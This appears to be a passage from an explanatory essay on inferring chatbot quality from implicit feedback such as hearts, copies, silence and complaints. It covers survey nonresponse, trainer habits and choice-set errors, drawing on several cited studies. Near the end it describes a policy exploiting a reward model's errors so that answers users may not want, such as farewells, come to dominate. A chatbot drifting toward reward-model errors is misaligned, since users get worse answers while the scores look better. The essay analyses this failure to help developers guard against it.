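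The weights help only if the network's inputs include something other than satisfaction itself that distinguishes likely responders from unlikely ones. If the inputs are the same for all the users in the example, the network predicts a 2% response rate for everyone, so the weights are equal and the estimate stays at 75%. The offline test couldn't reveal this error because it compared predictions only with the ratings of people who had responded.

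A smaller survey with a high response rate is safer. With 300 yeses and 100 noes from 20,000 requests, π could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99.5%, depending on what the users who didn't respond think. If the developer instead pays 500 randomly chosen users to respond, and 240 say yes and 160 say no, π must be between 48% and 68%, whatever the other 100 think. Payment may change how people answer, but that seems a smaller risk than getting no answer from 98% of users.

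Recommender companies already use random surveys in this way. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, then weighting the responses to correct for sampling and nonresponse. Meta's earlier rules for identifying interests from behavior had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the interests they identified were wrong. *USM* (2024) likewise uses a separate model of who submits a survey. In live tests, its method reduced survey-reported rates of sexual or inappropriate videos by 1.44% to 3.9%.

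### What silence means from different people

A survey can also show that two users with the same reaction mean different things by silence. The clearest evidence comes from *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), in which people trained a virtual dog to chase rats away. A rat appeared every two seconds, the dog ran to one of four sides, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

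In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer mostly rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In six, the trainer mostly punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones, so silence meant approval, and in the other three the trainer rarely gave any feedback. Many of the volunteers had trained real dogs, and those with experience were more likely to rely on rewards. Paid online workers who trained the same dog gave both kinds of feedback in 85% of sessions. A developer therefore can't assume that one group's habits hold for another.

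Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by two numbers. The chance of silence after a move the trainer considers correct is μ+, and the chance after one the trainer considers wrong is μ−. Trainers also misjudge a move or press the wrong button with probability ε. Silence then multiplies the odds that the move was correct by

[(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−].

The table starts from even odds and sets ε to 5%.

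| Trainer | μ+ | μ− | Chance the move was correct, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |

In a log of hearts or copies, users can't mark an answer as bad, so μ− is 1. Without mistakes, the formula reduces to μ+, which is 1 − e(x). Silence then never counts in an answer's favor, and how much it counts against the answer depends on how often the user hearts answers they want. If a user wants 60% of answers and hearts half of those, there is a 43% chance that they wanted an answer they left unmarked. If they heart only one in fifty of the answers they want, the chance is still about 60%, so their silence is almost no evidence against an answer.

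The learning program works out which kind of trainer it has from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which move is right. If the trainer tends to be silent after known mistakes, silence in other situations probably means disapproval too. With real trainers, this program learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence.

Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent had to find a goal on a grid. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right behavior.

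| What the program assumed | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it inferred the habit | 69 | 76 |
| The correct habit | 65 | 51 |
| Silence is uninformative | 153 | 191 |
| The opposite habit | Usually failed | Usually failed |

Ignoring silence is slow but safe, whereas misreading it can prevent learning altogether. Inferring the habit costs little when the trainer's behavior is consistent.

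This is still a proposal for chatbots. The dog's trainers were trying to teach tasks that had right answers, whereas chatbot users mostly want to get something done. A developer can't tell from a log of hearts whether a user likes more answers or reacts more readily. To separate the two, the developer would need to know how good some of each user's answers were, either from surveys or from questions with checkable answers. Four hundred survey responses would be far too few to cover users individually, so the developer would have to group people with similar habits.

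Habits also change. One trainer rewarded every correct move at first, then only some as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. If chatbot users do the same, hearts will become rarer as the answers get better, and a reward model with a fixed e(x) will score the better answers lower than the earlier ones.

### Complaints as a source of negatives

Users who never press a button may still object in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 108 real conversations. In one of their two datasets, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onward contained feedback. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Their definition of negative feedback includes rephrasing a request and asking for more detail, which a fairly satisfied user might also do.

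Finding the complaints automatically is harder. When a language model read whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked did contain some. These errors would matter less if they were random, but a model probably misses polite complaints more often than blunt ones.

Complaints also have a propensity, which is the rate at which unhappy users complain. Suppose users copy 6% of answers and complain about 8%. If both signals are always correct, p(x) must be between 6% and 92%, and the log can't narrow that range without some knowledge of the complaint propensity. A survey could supply it, as it does for copying.

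Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. When the stronger model saw the complaints, one smaller model's score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 on short questions but fell from 28.0 to 23.4 on long, detailed requests. They suggest that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

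Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the scoring is partly at fault. They had models rewrite answers with and without the user's feedback and checked whether each rewrite fixed the problem. On real conversations, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the rewrite with feedback fixed the problem, a language model comparing the two rewrites preferred that one 34% of the time if the large model had written them and 54% if the small model had.

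Their figures for real conversations are less certain than they look, because the program that checked the fixes agreed only weakly with a human annotator. The two agreed much more closely on deliberately damaged answers, where feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% in one case and from 43% to 78% in another. Complaints therefore probably contain useful information that automated judges often miss.

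A complaint may also apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A language model classified 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The vegan complaint is still a valid record that one user didn't want that answer, and it belongs in an estimate of p(x), but it doesn't show that all pasta recipes should be vegan.

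### Options the user never had

Even an accurate record of what someone chose can mislead a developer who is wrong about which options that person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

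The robot learns by asking how probable the choice would be under each possible preference. The usual model makes the probability of choosing option c

exp(β · reward of c) / (sum of exp(β · reward) over all available options),

where β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. Suppose that, given both packets, people who like flashy packaging take the flashy one 90% of the time and bargain hunters take it 10% of the time. The robot then treats the purchase as nine-to-one evidence for flashy packaging. If the shopper saw only one packet, both types would have bought it, and the purchase is no evidence at all.

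Freedman and colleagues simulated this mistake with robots that learned from demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. They measured regret, the reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of routes. When the robot's assumed set included every route the person could have shown, plus a better one, average regret was 0.23. When the assumed set also left out some of the person's real options, average regret was 2.06. The median was zero in both cases, so a few large losses account for the averages.

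In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the least bad. If the robot assumed that the person was choosing from that route and better ones, the person seemed to have picked the worst. The robot then concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since that makes this reversal less likely.

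That advice suits a robot that can't know which options the person considered. A chatbot developer often does know, and should use the recorded options instead. Someone who copied a prose explanation chose between copying it and not copying it. Unless the screen also showed a block of code, the copy doesn't show that the user prefers prose to code. If the phone app has no copy button, copying wasn't an option, so the absence of a copy there carries no information.

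### Where the comparison with ecology breaks down

A policy moves toward answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly, whereas a species doesn't move toward places where a map wrongly predicts it. Any survey of the policy's answers therefore goes out of date. If farewells are 1% of a chatbot's answers, a random survey of 400 answers will include about four farewells, too few to show whether users like them. Training on hearts could then raise their share to 30%. A new survey of 400 would include about 120 farewells, enough to reveal the problem, but only after the policy had changed.

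The developer therefore has to survey each new version, preferably before most users receive it. People may also react differently to the new version. Observers put more effort into recording rare eucalypts, and users might similarly stop hearting a kind of message once it becomes common. The developer would therefore have to measure e(x) again along with p(x).

The other difference is that an ecologist can draw random background points from a map, because a region has a definite area and each square kilometer counts once, but there is no such map of possible answers. Random strings of words are nearly all gibberish, so in practice the background has to come from some chatbot's output, and prevalence depends on which chatbot. A prevalence of 60% describes one version of a chatbot answering one mix of questions, and it can change when the version or the mix changes.

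This also limits when classifiers of sightings are useful, because the frequency of conditions, f(x), cancels only if the positives and the background come from the same source. Suppose a developer compares answers copied in January with background answers from March, after the share of replies containing code has fallen from 40% to 20%. Even if users are equally likely to want code and prose, and equally likely to copy them, code is twice as common among the copies as in the background, and prose is three quarters as common. The classifier will therefore rate code 2.7 times as highly as prose. Drawing both samples from the same version and the same questions removes this error, but leaves the reward model with no evidence about answers that version never gives.
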